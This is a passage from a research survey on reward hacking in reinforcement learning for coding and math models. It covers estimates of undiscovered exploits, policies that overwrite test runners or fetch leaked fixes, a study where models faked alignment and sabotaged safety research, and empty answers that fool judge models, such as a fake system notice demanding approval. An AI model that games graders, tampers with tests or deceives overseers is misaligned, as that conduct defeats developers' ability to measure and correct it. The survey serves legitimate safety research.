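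log *n* + (*n* − 1) · (−1/*n*) = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For 1,000 samples this comes to 5.9 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A million samples bring it to only 12.8.

With pass/fail tests, most programs tie, so the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. If best-of-*n* selection picks at random among the passing programs, the divergence cannot exceed log(1/*q*), where *q* is the starting pass rate. For a policy that starts with a 20% pass rate, that limit is about 1.6 nats, however many samples it draws.

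A similar result gives the minimum KL divergence between the starting policy and one that writes only exploits. It is log(1/*p*) nats, where *p* is the starting policy's exploit rate, so a rate of 0.001 gives 6.9 nats. In this ideal case, KL divergence is just the exploit rate on a logarithmic scale. Real training also changes things like style and length, which increases the measured divergence without making exploits more likely.

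*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) has the best-known plots of true and proxy reward against KL divergence. Gao and colleagues optimized policies against a learned reward model, which gives graded scores, and tracked a second score that stood in for the true objective. With more optimization, the proxy score kept rising while the true score peaked and then fell.

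Such smooth curves probably don't suit test suites. Harder selection on graded scores keeps favoring outputs whose scores are more inflated, but a program that passes a pass/fail test suite can't score any higher. On the harder task in the previous section, ideal training would raise the pass rate to 100% and the correct share to 9%, with the correct share never falling.

Real runs can also change abruptly. A curve fitted to the first 80 steps of the overwrite-tests runs would not have predicted the cheating that later dominated them. Averages over many tasks may look smoother, because exploits become common at different times in different tasks. Gao-style curves are also more plausible for graded code rewards, such as the speedup in KernelBench.

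The gap itself is still worth reporting. When Ray optimized template choices against the flawed math checker, the average reward reached 0.97, but the strict checker accepted only 15% of the answers. For a pass/fail suite, plotting the share of solutions that pass and the share that are correct at each training step shows the gap without assuming any curve.

### Exploits that nobody has seen

A red team that has found and repaired five kinds of exploit also needs to know how many remain. Testers face the same question in fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs in the hope of making it crash. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows an answer from ecology. Each input is like an animal caught in a survey, and each kind of program behavior is a species. The species caught only once indicate how many have escaped. If *f*₁ species appear exactly once in *n* samples, the Good–Turing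 estimate of the chance that the next sample belongs to a new species is

*f*₁/*n*.

Böhme ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, on an image-processing library and counted each path through the program as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. No input had caused a crash, and a crash would have counted as a new species, so the estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also recommends treating the estimate as an upper bound when a search has found no errors.

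For independent samples, though, the zero-find bound is three divided by 63.6 million, or about 5 in 100 million, which is roughly 150 times lower than the Good–Turing figure. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful once a red team has found some exploits. If 10,000 samples contain five kinds of exploit, two of which appear only once, the chance that the next sample shows a new kind is about 2 in 10,000. This is also a rough estimate of the remaining exploit rate if the team repairs all five kinds without opening new gaps.

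Böhme also uses the Chao1 formula to estimate the total number of species. With *S* species found so far, of which *f*₂ appear exactly twice, the estimate is

*S* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) · *f*₁²/(2*f*₂).

After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, and the formula estimated a total of about 6,370. After a week, AFL had found 5,392, and the estimate had settled at 5,408. If the later estimate is right, the early one was about 18% too high.

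The same formula applies to Rajan's three runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the excerpt if each run is treated as a sample and each exploitable task as a species. The runs found exploits on 35 of the 49 tasks, and the published totals imply that 6 tasks appeared in one run, 8 in two and 21 in all three. The estimated total number of exploitable tasks is 35 + (2/3) · 36/16 = 36.5. Three runs are very few for this method, but they probably found most of the tasks that this attacker could exploit with this prompt. The estimate does not measure how many of the remaining tasks a different attacker could exploit.

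*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects such estimates for fuzzing because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and because the samples are not independent. Both objections apply to exploits. Two patches that store the expected answers for different tasks could count as one kind of exploit or two, and the estimate changes with the choice. A workable rule is to count two exploits as one kind if a single repair blocks both.

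Dependence between samples is harder to fix. Many fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so the chance of finding a particular error can rise during the search. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites earlier work showing that existing estimates greatly understate the remaining risk. This feedback is even more direct in reinforcement learning, because each reward changes the policy that produces the next samples.

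### The rising price of new exploits

Finding a new exploit can require a very different budget from finding a known one. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analyzed more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines halved the time to find the same bugs, but finding each additional bug in the same time required multiplying the number of machines. In their hypothetical example, a company that finds five new bugs by using 100 times as many machines would find at most about five more with another hundredfold increase.

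If exploits follow the same pattern, a red team can estimate what a larger search would add. Suppose it found four kinds of exploit in 120 samples and seven in 3,000, so that 25 times as many samples turned up three more kinds. A target run of 75,000 samples is another 25 times larger, so sampling alone would turn up about three more. This is only an analogy to Böhme and Falk's results on fuzzers, and they simulated extra machines by rescaling the times in their data. Training can also make a rare exploit much more common in a target run than it was in the red team's samples.

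### Forecasting rare exploits from small samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a model would give a harmful answer to each of many requests. They then used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. For a code reward, the same method would use tasks instead of requests and estimate the probability that a sample for each task is an exploit.

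The method turns each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and assumes that the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. It fits the line to the ten highest scores. As a simplified example with two points, suppose that the top 1% of 1,000 tasks have exploit rates of at least 0.1%, and that the worst task has a rate of 1%. A tenfold increase in tasks then lowers −log *p* by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If each further tenfold increase lowers it by another third, the worst of 10,000 tasks would have an exploit rate of about 4.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

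Across several models and sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were within a factor of 10 of the true value. The average error on the logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method. These results depend on later requests coming from the same distribution as earlier ones, so a forecast from easy tasks would not carry over to hard ones.

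Applying the method to exploits would also take more samples. For most of their tests, Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model. An exploit can take many forms, so a red team would have to estimate the rate of exploits by sampling. If that rate were far below 0.1%, 1,000 samples per task would usually contain no exploits.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model produces a rare harmful output. The method samples from an altered model that produces the harmful behavior more often, then weights each result by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered model's. Suppose an attacker writes a certain exploit in half of its samples and the starting policy writes it once in 10,000.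 Each copy then has a weight of 0.0002. If 250 of the attacker's 500 samples contain the exploit, the estimated rate for the starting policy is 250 × 0.0002/500, or one in 10,000. Drawing 500 samples from the starting policy itself would probably have found no exploit. In tests on harmful answers, sycophancy and hallucination, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

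A policy trained to find exploits could serve as the altered model. But it often settles on one exploit, and the estimate would then miss other exploits that the starting policy sometimes writes. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing the original model's probabilities into the altered model's. The method also requires access to both models' probabilities, which a commercial model may not provide.

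### Whether the budget measures robustness

A budget metric is useful in practice because it gives developers a number to track across versions of the tests and a rule for when to stop. Fuzzing researchers use or propose similar rules. Lee and Böhme, in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe stopping when the estimated chance of finding anything new falls below a threshold. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, suggest a minimum rate, such as ten newly covered program branches every 15 minutes.

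A red team could decide that an exploit rate below one in 10,000 is acceptable and stop after 30,000 samples without an exploit. After every repair, the count would have to start again with fresh samples, because reusing the programs that guided the repair would make the repaired tests look stronger than they are.

However, the number depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The exploitable share of Rajan's tasks more than doubled with a newer model, and a developer who had relied on the older figure would have had to start again. Whatever the budget, a result from one attacker doesn't limit what a better one could find. To compare attackers fairly, *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) suggests an approach from fuzzing that measures each tool against all the bugs that any of the tools found. By that standard, each of Rajan's three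 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the excerpt found 80% to 83% of the 35 tasks that the runs found in total. That total is still a lower bound, since a new attacker could find more.

Rankings can also change with the budget. When Angell and colleagues took only the most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. With repeated sampling, Qwen at first gave harmful answers to more requests, but Llama overtook it after 1,000 samples per request. After 10,000 samples, the shares were 74% for Llama and 64% for Qwen. Two test suites could switch ranks in the same way, so someone who compares them at a single budget may pick the wrong one.

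An average exploit rate can hide a task that is easy to exploit. Suppose one task in a suite of 1,000 has an exploit rate of 50% and the rest have none. The average is 0.05%, the same as in a suite where every task has a rate of 0.05%. The first suite needs one repair, while the second may have a grader flaw that affects every task. Even if a red team spreads 3,000 samples over 1,000 tasks and finds no exploits, only the average rate is probably below 0.1%. Each task has had just three samples, so any task could still have an exploit rate of up to 63%.

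Because the policy changes during training, a run without exploits bounds only the average exploit rate of the policies sampled along the way. The latest policy may have a much higher rate. The hacking that Lu and colleagues observed, for example, rose sharply only after 50 steps. After a training run without exploits, a red team could freeze the final policy and draw new independent samples from it. This gives a valid bound for that policy, but not for one trained longer.

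An exploit budget is most useful for comparing versions of the same tests under the same attacker. If the attacker needed 200 samples per exploit before a repair to the tests and 5,000 afterward, and correct solutions still pass, the repair probably helped. This result is much weaker evidence that a different policy would also need 5,000 samples.

### What a budget report should include

An exploit count becomes more useful when the report also gives the budget behind it and the searches that failed. An invented report for a suite of 500 tasks might contain:

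| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Starting policy of the target run, ordinary prompt, no sight of the tests |
| Budget | 200 samples per task, 100,000 in total, of which the tests evaluated 96,000 |
| Confirmed exploits | 240, or 2.5 per 1,000 evaluated samples |
| Tasks exploited | 6 after 10 samples each, 15 after 50, 31 after 200 |
| Tasks without an exploit | 469, each with an upper bound of about 1.5% |
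| Kinds of exploit | 9, of which 3 appeared once |
| Planted exploits found | 4 of 5 |
| Cost | Model fees, GPU-hours and hours of human review, listed separately |

The number of exploited tasks was still rising when this search ended, so a larger budget would probably find more. Three kinds of exploit appeared only once, which suggests that this attacker would find a new kind in about 3 of every 100,000 samples. But the 469 clean tasks are not necessarily safe. If the target run samples each task eight times on ten separate occasions, a task with a 1.5% exploit rate would produce about one exploit on average, even before training makes exploits more common.

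## What ordinary training runs learn from weak tests

A red-team run is meant to predict what a policy will learn in the target run. To judge its prediction, developers need to know what happens when models train on ordinary test suites that nobody has deliberately weakened. Wrong programs do earn rewards there, but it is less clear how much harm they do. The harm seems to depend on whether the wrong programs share anything a policy can learn.

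### Wrong patches in data that tests selected

Some developers use tests to choose examples for a model to imitate. SWE-smith, a project that makes coding tasks by inserting bugs into repositories, released 5,016 records of an agent's work, each ending in a patch. Its developers had kept only records whose patches passed the tests, and had used them to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B. Rajan recovered 3,973 of the patches, of which 280 matched the reference solution. For each task in 12 repositories, he then took one patch that did not match, ran it and the reference solution, and compared their behavior. He did the same with a similar set of records released by R2E-Gym.

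| | SWE-smith | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Patches with a clear result | 873 | 485 |
| Differ from the reference on an input the task describes | 169 (19.4%) | 81 (16.7%) |
| First model reviewer judged them wrong | 60 (6.9%) | 26 (5.4%) |
| 95% interval for that share | 5.4–8.7% | 3.7–7.7% |
| Both model reviewers judged them wrong | 56 (6.4%) | 25 (5.2%) |

Rajan gives the interval for SWE-smith, and the interval for R2E-Gym comes from applying the standard Wilson formula to his counts. He also found 9 wrong patches among 384 sampled records (2.3%) in a third set, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. The same formula gives an interval of 1.2% to 4.4% for that set.

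Models made all of these judgments. For SWE-smith, Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 patches that differed on a described input. It judged 60 to be wrong and 91 to differ harmlessly, such as in the order of results, and could not decide on 18. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did not see those verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 but marked 32 others as wrong. Counting every patch that either model rejected would raise the rate to 10.5%. The intervals in the table cover only sampling error, not this disagreement or the choice of repositories, since Rajan's 12 were not a random sample of the 123 in SWE-smith.

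The rates exclude patches that matched the reference. Including them would lower the share of wrong patches to about 6.4% for SWE-smith and 4.6% for R2E-Gym, if the audited repositories are typical.

Many of the wrong patches look like incomplete work. One loaded only 400 of the 589 components that a syntax highlighter needed. Another dropped two security checks from a server that issues login tokens. A third set a website cookie for every subdomain even when the user had turned that option off. But a few special-cased the tests, including one that checked for the exact path used in a test.

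A model wrote the patches, the tests filtered them once, and another model learned to imitate the ones that passed. The audits therefore measure how many wrong programs a weak suite accepts before optimization can make them more common, and don't show what a policy learns from RL on the tests.

The share of tasks with exploitable tests can be much higher than the share of a policy's rewarded programs that are wrong. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 17,861 training tasks from three datasets, including R2E-Gym. Every task had passed the usual check that its tests fail on the buggy code and pass on the reference. A model then wrote plausible wrong patches and scored them with the grader used in training. On 5,351 tasks (30%), a wrong patch earned the full reward. A task counts if even one wrong patch passes, however rarely a policy would write it, so finding exploits on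 30% of tasks does not imply that 30% of a policy's rewarded programs are wrong.

### A controlled comparison on short problems

To find out whether such rewards harm a policy, Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained the same model on weak and stronger tests. Each run trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO for 400 steps on 250 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. In five runs, the policy earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per problem. In the other five, it had to pass about 105 automatically generated tests instead. Everything else was the same, and Zhang fixed the main analysis before running the experiment.

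On 292 held-out problems, the policy trained with the larger suites scored 0.20 percentage points higher than the one trained with the weak tests, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided in advance that a loss below 1.5 points was acceptable, so the weak tests met the criterion. That margin was generous, because training raised scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval. A loss of 1.5 points would have canceled more than half of the average gain. The interval excludes losses above about 0.75 points, which is still roughly a third of that gain.

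The weak tests had a much larger effect on the training reward, which was 8.4 points higher than with the generated tests. A developer who looked only at the reward would have thought the weak tests produced a better policy.

About 15% of the programs rewarded by the original tests, 2,821 in all, failed the generated ones. Zhang classified all of these failures using written rules that a person had approved, and found that 48% of the programs were wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). Most of the others failed for reasons such as a faulty generated test, an input that the task did not allow, or a different convention for the answer. Roughly 7% of rewarded programs were therefore wrong. This estimate also depends on how much proof the rules require to call a program wrong, since an earlier version classed 69% of the 2,821 as wrong.

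The share of rewarded programs that failed the generated tests hardly changed during training. It was 14.5% in the first quarter of the run and 15.2% in the last. Zhang then trained two other small models for 800 steps, and the share did not grow in those runs either. The result for one of them is weak, because the experiment would have missed a rise of four percentage points more than half the time.

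This stability fits the earlier result that ideal training on a single task leaves the ratio of exploits to correct programs unchanged. Some updates did favor only wrong programs, because in 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every passing program failed the generated ones. Even so, wrong programs did not become more common overall.

Sampling before training helped predict where false passes would occur. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured what share of those passing the original tests failed the generated ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the corresponding share during training, where 1 means identical rankings. On training problems flagged by sampling, 46% of rewarded programs failed the generated tests, compared with 2% on the others. But 16 samples are too few to find rare bugs, and training exposed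 false passes on 74 problems that had been marked as clean.

The small average difference could hide harm on particular kinds of problem. On 47 held-out problems whose original tests were weak, the policy trained on the generated tests was 1.6 points ahead, compared with 0.03 points on the other 81 MBPP problems. However, Zhang found this pattern after seeing the data, and in a second model the policy trained on the generated tests was 1.4 points behind on the weakly tested problems.

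### Why a weak suite is not simply a noisy one

A common explanation for results like Zhang's is that RL tolerates a noisy reward. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this by corrupting the rewards on MBPP. In their main experiment, they reversed the test results for a problem's whole group of programs with probability *p*, choosing again at random each time the problem came up. Averaged over two late checkpoints, Qwen3 8B scored within one point of its clean-reward result at every noise rate they tested up to 20%, about two points lower at 30%, and much lower from 40%. The uncertainty is larger than the small differences. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and all the scores come from the same 90 validation problems.

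The mathematics of GRPO explains why so much noise of this kind does little harm. Suppose every reward in a group changes from *r* to 1 − *r*. Each program's distance from the group's average keeps its size but changes sign, and the standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage *A* becomes −*A*. The average advantage is then

(1 − *p*)*A* + *p*(−*A*) = (1 − 2*p*)*A*.

At 20% noise, the average push has 60% of its usual strength and still points in the right direction, but at 50% noise it disappears. The actual update can differ from this average because training algorithms usually limit the size of each change.

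A gap in a test suite causes the same error on every attempt, so more training cannot average it away as it can with resampled noise. With resampled noise of 20%, the faulty leap-year program `year % 4 == 0` would earn a reward in 20% of cases and a correct program in 80%, so training would still favor the correct program. The suite from the first section rewards both programs every time. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled experiments do not cover such persistent blind spots.

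An average over all wrong programs can hide one that the tests accept. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) evaluates a reward by the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the difference is positive, errors mostly slow learning, and if it is zero or negative, extra computing power will not help. The leap-year suite might accept every correct program and reject 95% of the wrong programs a policy writes, for a difference of 0.95. But it accepts `year % 4 == 0`, so the difference for that program alone is zero.

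In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) also describe verifier errors by their average rates and use these rates to correct the training signal. They report better results with artificial and real errors. But a correction based only on the reward and the average error rates cannot distinguish an exploit from a correct program that earned the same reward.

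Some evidence suggests that systematic errors do more damage than random ones. Zhang reports that Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic false positives in arithmetic tasks. Systematic errors could leave a policy stuck at a lower level or make training collapse, and the damage depended more on which errors occurred than on how many. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the test runner with models that predicted whether each test would pass. With real tests, the policy's best score was 0.900. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.704 early in the run and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it rose. There was only one run per judge, and the team does not claim to have identified an exploit, but random noise would not normally produce this pattern.

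### What policies gain from stronger tests

Two other comparisons found larger effects than Zhang did. He and colleagues, in *HARDTESTGEN*, trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 contest problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own. They then measured how often a single program solved a problem, and how often at least one of ten did, on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench:

| Model | One program | Ten programs |
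|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| After training on TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| After training on the new tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

The gap with ten programs is 8 problems out of 105, from one training run with each set of tests. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding wrong programs, because TACO's tests reject some correct ones too. In the team's separate evaluation, TACO's tests rejected about 21% of the correct programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, while the new tests rejected about 8%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from rewarding correct programs that TACO's tests would have failed.

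A related experiment shows how uncertain differences of one or two points are. He and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on about 5,000 of its own solutions, which were either all correct, all wrong or a random mixture. The model trained only on wrong solutions solved 34.0% of the problems with one program per problem, compared with 32.8% for the mixture and 36.0% for correct solutions. All three versions did worse than the original model.

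Liu and colleagues ran a closer comparison, using the tasks on which wrong patches had earned full reward. They strengthened the tests and changed nothing else. New tests had to accept the reference and check behavior that followed from the bug report or the software's existing public behavior. This worked for 92% of the tasks. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 of them, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones.

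The policy trained on the stronger tests did better on SWE-bench Verified at every checkpoint compared. After 200 steps it solved 59.1% of the problems, while the policy trained on the original tests never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. However, most of the paper's comparisons rest on a single run. All the tasks also came from the 30% that the audit found too easy to pass, so strengthening the tests across a whole dataset would probably help less.

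Part of the difference may come from how the run chose its tasks. Once all eight programs for a task passed, the system never sampled that task again. With the original tests, it had dropped 41% of tasks after 250 steps, compared with 29% with the stronger tests. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to wrong patches that the original tests accepted. If they are right, weak tests harmed training by removing tasks before the policy could solve them, even if the policy never learned a general way to cheat. As far as the published setup shows, Zhang's runs had no such rule, so they would not have had this problem.

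### Bugs on one task and shortcuts on many

The results are easier to reconcile if we consider whether an exploit on one task helps the policy pass another. The honest bugs in Zhang's experiment mostly did not help on other tasks. On the problem with the largest persistent source of false passes, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong differed from one another. A search of the whole collection found no signs of deliberate cheating. The untrained models had also produced most of the characteristic wrong answers. On 9 of the 11 problems Zhang checked, these answers were at least as common among the untrained model's false passes as among those after training.

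Training reinforces a shortcut much faster if it works on every task. Suppose each training step uses 32 of 250 tasks. A bug that passes the tests on only one task can earn a reward about once every eight steps, when that task is sampled. Replacing `run_tests()` can earn a reward on any task at any step, and each reward makes the policy more likely to do it on the other tasks. This is probably why cheating came to dominate the overwrite-tests runs within 200 steps, while false passes on MBPP stayed near 15%.

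Liu and colleagues found a repeatable error that nobody had planted. Their policy used tools by writing commands in a fixed format, and the software that read the commands silently repaired some malformed ones, so a sample containing them could still earn a reward. In a long run on 160 tasks, the team penalized only commands that were still invalid after this repair. The solve rate reached about 75%, then began to collapse after 42 passes through the tasks, as formatting problems appeared. A run that also checked the original text never collapsed. These were single runs, and the weakness was in the software around the tests, but they show how a small error can spread when any task can reward it.

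The distinction between bugs and shortcuts is not fixed. A policy that stores the answers to one task can't use them on the next, but it may also have learned that storing answers works. The models Khalifa and colleagues trained on an arithmetic puzzle later cheated on programming problems in a different way. Zhang's experiment may also have been too small for such habits to form, since it used short problems and models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Zhang cites work on longer tasks in which the gap between passing and correct solutions widened by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size.

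Held-out scores can also miss that a policy has learned to exploit weak tests. Zhang and Liu measured how well their policies solved new problems under stronger tests, and a policy could do well on that measure and still exploit a weak grader. In the overwrite-tests runs, for example, the policy sometimes solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway. A red team checking whether its prediction came true should therefore evaluate the target policy on weak tests as well as strong ones.

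### Hacking in production environments

Most of the evidence so far comes from small models or public datasets. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025) describes a model trained at Anthropic in some of the company's own production coding environments. The researchers first gave a pretrained model information about ways to hack rewards, through synthetic documents or prompts, and the model learned to use these hacks during RL.

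The effects went beyond coding. The trained model pretended to share its developers' aims in 50% of responses in one evaluation and sabotaged safety research in 12% of cases in another. The team largely prevented this spread by changing the training instructions so that the model no longer associated hacking with wider misbehavior, although it hacked just as often. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed up this work in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and released their models and data, so other researchers can study the question without access to Anthropic's environments.

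The Anthropic study shows that RL can make hacking common in environments built for real training. But the team chose the environments and told the model about the exploits beforehand, so the study does not measure how often an ordinary production run learns to hack. Zhang's policies were not told about exploits, and their wrong programs appear to have been ordinary errors rather than hacks. The lack of growth on MBPP therefore does not rule out rapid growth in a production run where the model knows about a reusable exploit.

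Public models also search for answers that their developers did not mean them to find. In the sealed tests described in the first section, Gui found that these searches were rare on easy problems and more common on hard ones, and that they usually began after a legitimate attempt had stalled. He did not count routine browsing of a project's history or fixes that a model recalled from its training data. He thinks the models learned this habit in RL environments where the answer was accessible.

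That explanation is plausible, but Gui did not train any models, so he cannot distinguish it from a general tendency to look for useful information. His tasks were also unusually hard. To test the explanation, researchers would have to train copies of one model, some with access to the answer and some without, then compare them in a sealed environment.

When an environment is not sealed, an agent can pass more tests by looking up existing answers. Liu and colleagues ran an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B on 60 SWE-bench Pro trials with the default settings, which left later project history and the internet available. It passed 39 trials, and the team found that it had obtained the fix, its source code or the hidden tests in 19 of the 60. With access to both the history and the internet blocked, it passed 30 trials and the team found no such cases. In a training environment with the same leak,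 the retrieved fixes would earn full reward, so red teams need to inspect how the agent obtained a program as well as what the program does.

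## Predicting which exploit a training run will find first

A test suite may accept many exploits, but a training run usually makes only one or two of them common. The tests alone are not enough to predict which, because reinforcement learning can reward only the programs that the policy actually writes. The same problem arises when language models grade math answers. Lyu and colleagues recount that Huang and colleagues trained policies against two small judge models. One judge accepted many nonsense answers when tested on its own, but the policy trained against it never learned to exploit it. A policy did learn to exploit the other judge, a more accurate model that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned from the first.

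### Propensity, acceptance and exposure

Lyu and colleagues explain this by combining two quantities. *Propensity* is how often the starting policy produces a given kind of exploit, without further training. The false-positive rate is the share of those exploits that the grader accepts. Multiplying both by *N*, the number of samples per training step, gives the *exposure*:

exposure = *N* × propensity × false-positive rate.

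An exploit's exposure is the expected number of times it is rewarded per step at the start of the run. With 256 samples per step, an exploit that the policy writes 2% of the time and the grader accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. One that always passes but appears in only 0.2% of samples has an exposure of about 0.5. If exploits take hold after earning a roughly fixed number of rewards, the one with the highest exposure should take hold first.

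Small experiments in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) show the effect of propensity when acceptance stays fixed. The company trained Llama-3.2-1B to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded particular words. When it rewarded several words in one run, those that best suited the subject spread fastest. When it then rewarded each word in a separate run, "forgotten" rose from 7.8% of stories to half in 11 steps, while "copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" rose from 0.16% to 48% by step 100 and was still rising. The two lowest starting rates are imprecise because they represent only one or two stories in 640, but the results suggest that a rare exploit can still spread, only more slowly.

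### The experiment with seven judges

Lyu and colleagues tested exposure by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math problems, with language-model judges as the only source of reward. They tracked 14 patterns of empty answer already known to fool such judges. The patterns include a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, a fake system notice with instructions to give a positive verdict, and a claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer correct.

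Each judge graded a typical example of each pattern on 471 problems, which gave its false-positive rate for each pattern. One judge accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of the problems, while another accepted "{" on 84.7% and almost never accepted the others.

The policy produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted them all would have started with an exposure below 0.03. The team therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. They prepared three versions of the policy and rotated the patterns' shares of the examples, so that each pattern made up 0.3% in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. Because the shares did not depend on what the judges accepted, the experiment could separate propensity from acceptance. Before training, the team measured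 propensity from 4,000 samples per policy and problem set, and recorded every exposure.

The 36 main runs used GRPO for 300 steps:

- Four judges graded 24 runs, half on hard problems and half on easy ones. The original policy had solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times.
- Three other judges, held back to test whether the results would carry over, graded nine runs on hard problems.
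- Three control runs used a policy whose fine-tuning data contained none of the patterns.

In 12 runs, at least one pattern reached onset, the sustained 5-point rise described earlier. The pattern with the highest exposure (false-positive rate times propensity) reached onset first in all 12. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in only six of these runs, and the one with the highest propensity in two. In five runs, the first pattern to reach onset was highest on neither factor.

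Exposure's advantage over the false-positive rate looks smaller when we include patterns that never took hold. Suppose we pick one pattern that reached onset and one that did not, at random from the first 24 runs. The pattern that reached onset has the higher exposure 97.4% of the time, the higher false-positive rate 93.7% of the time and the higher propensity 84.7% of the time. The false-positive rate probably does well here because it rules out the many patterns a judge almost never accepts. It is less useful for choosing among the few that remain.

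A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. The team repeated the comparison by Huang and colleagues and got the same ordering. The more accurate judge, with 97.9% accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers, accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The less accurate judge, at 93.3%, accepted "{" on only 13% of problems, and a policy exploited it in one run of three.

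No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 reached onset in the main runs. The team had found this threshold with the first four judges, and it correctly indicated whether exploitation occurred in eight of the nine runs with new judges.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, all on hard problems. On easy problems, even patterns with an exposure as high as 9.4 never took hold. The judges accepted the patterns 14.7% of the time on both sets, so acceptance cannot explain the difference. An accepted exploit on a hard problem received about 2.6 times the advantage of one on an easy problem, because fewer correct answers in its group also earned a reward. However, the hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

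Exposure counts rewards but ignores how strongly each one changes the policy. Lyu and colleagues therefore also tried a score that compares an exploit with the other answers in its group. If *p* is the propensity, *f* the false-positive rate and *q* the share of all the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts, the score is

*p*(*f* − *q*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

The score is positive only when the judge accepts the exploit more often than it accepts an average answer. It also identified the first exploit in all 12 runs and separated patterns that reached onset from the rest slightly better than exposure did, at 99.3%. Most of the improvement came from easy problems, where the judges accepted so many ordinary answers that exploits had little or no advantage.

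### A stricter test with two patterns

The 12 successes are less independent than they look because the runs started from only three fine-tuned policies. The patterns also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would expect to appear by accident. To address both problems, the team prepared six new policies, each with only two patterns in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which one pattern had the higher propensity and the other had the higher false-positive rate, and recorded a prediction before training.

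There were three settings with two runs each. The table gives the measurements for the first run in each setting:

| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Reached onset first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of a superior method | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of a proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes |
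| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of a proof | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

The pattern with the higher exposure appeared first in all six runs, and it began within the predicted range of steps. Predictions based only on false-positive rates would have been wrong in the first two settings, and predictions based only on propensity would have been wrong in the third. The team had planned a different pair of patterns for the third setting but dropped it before training because sampling error could too easily have reversed the prediction.

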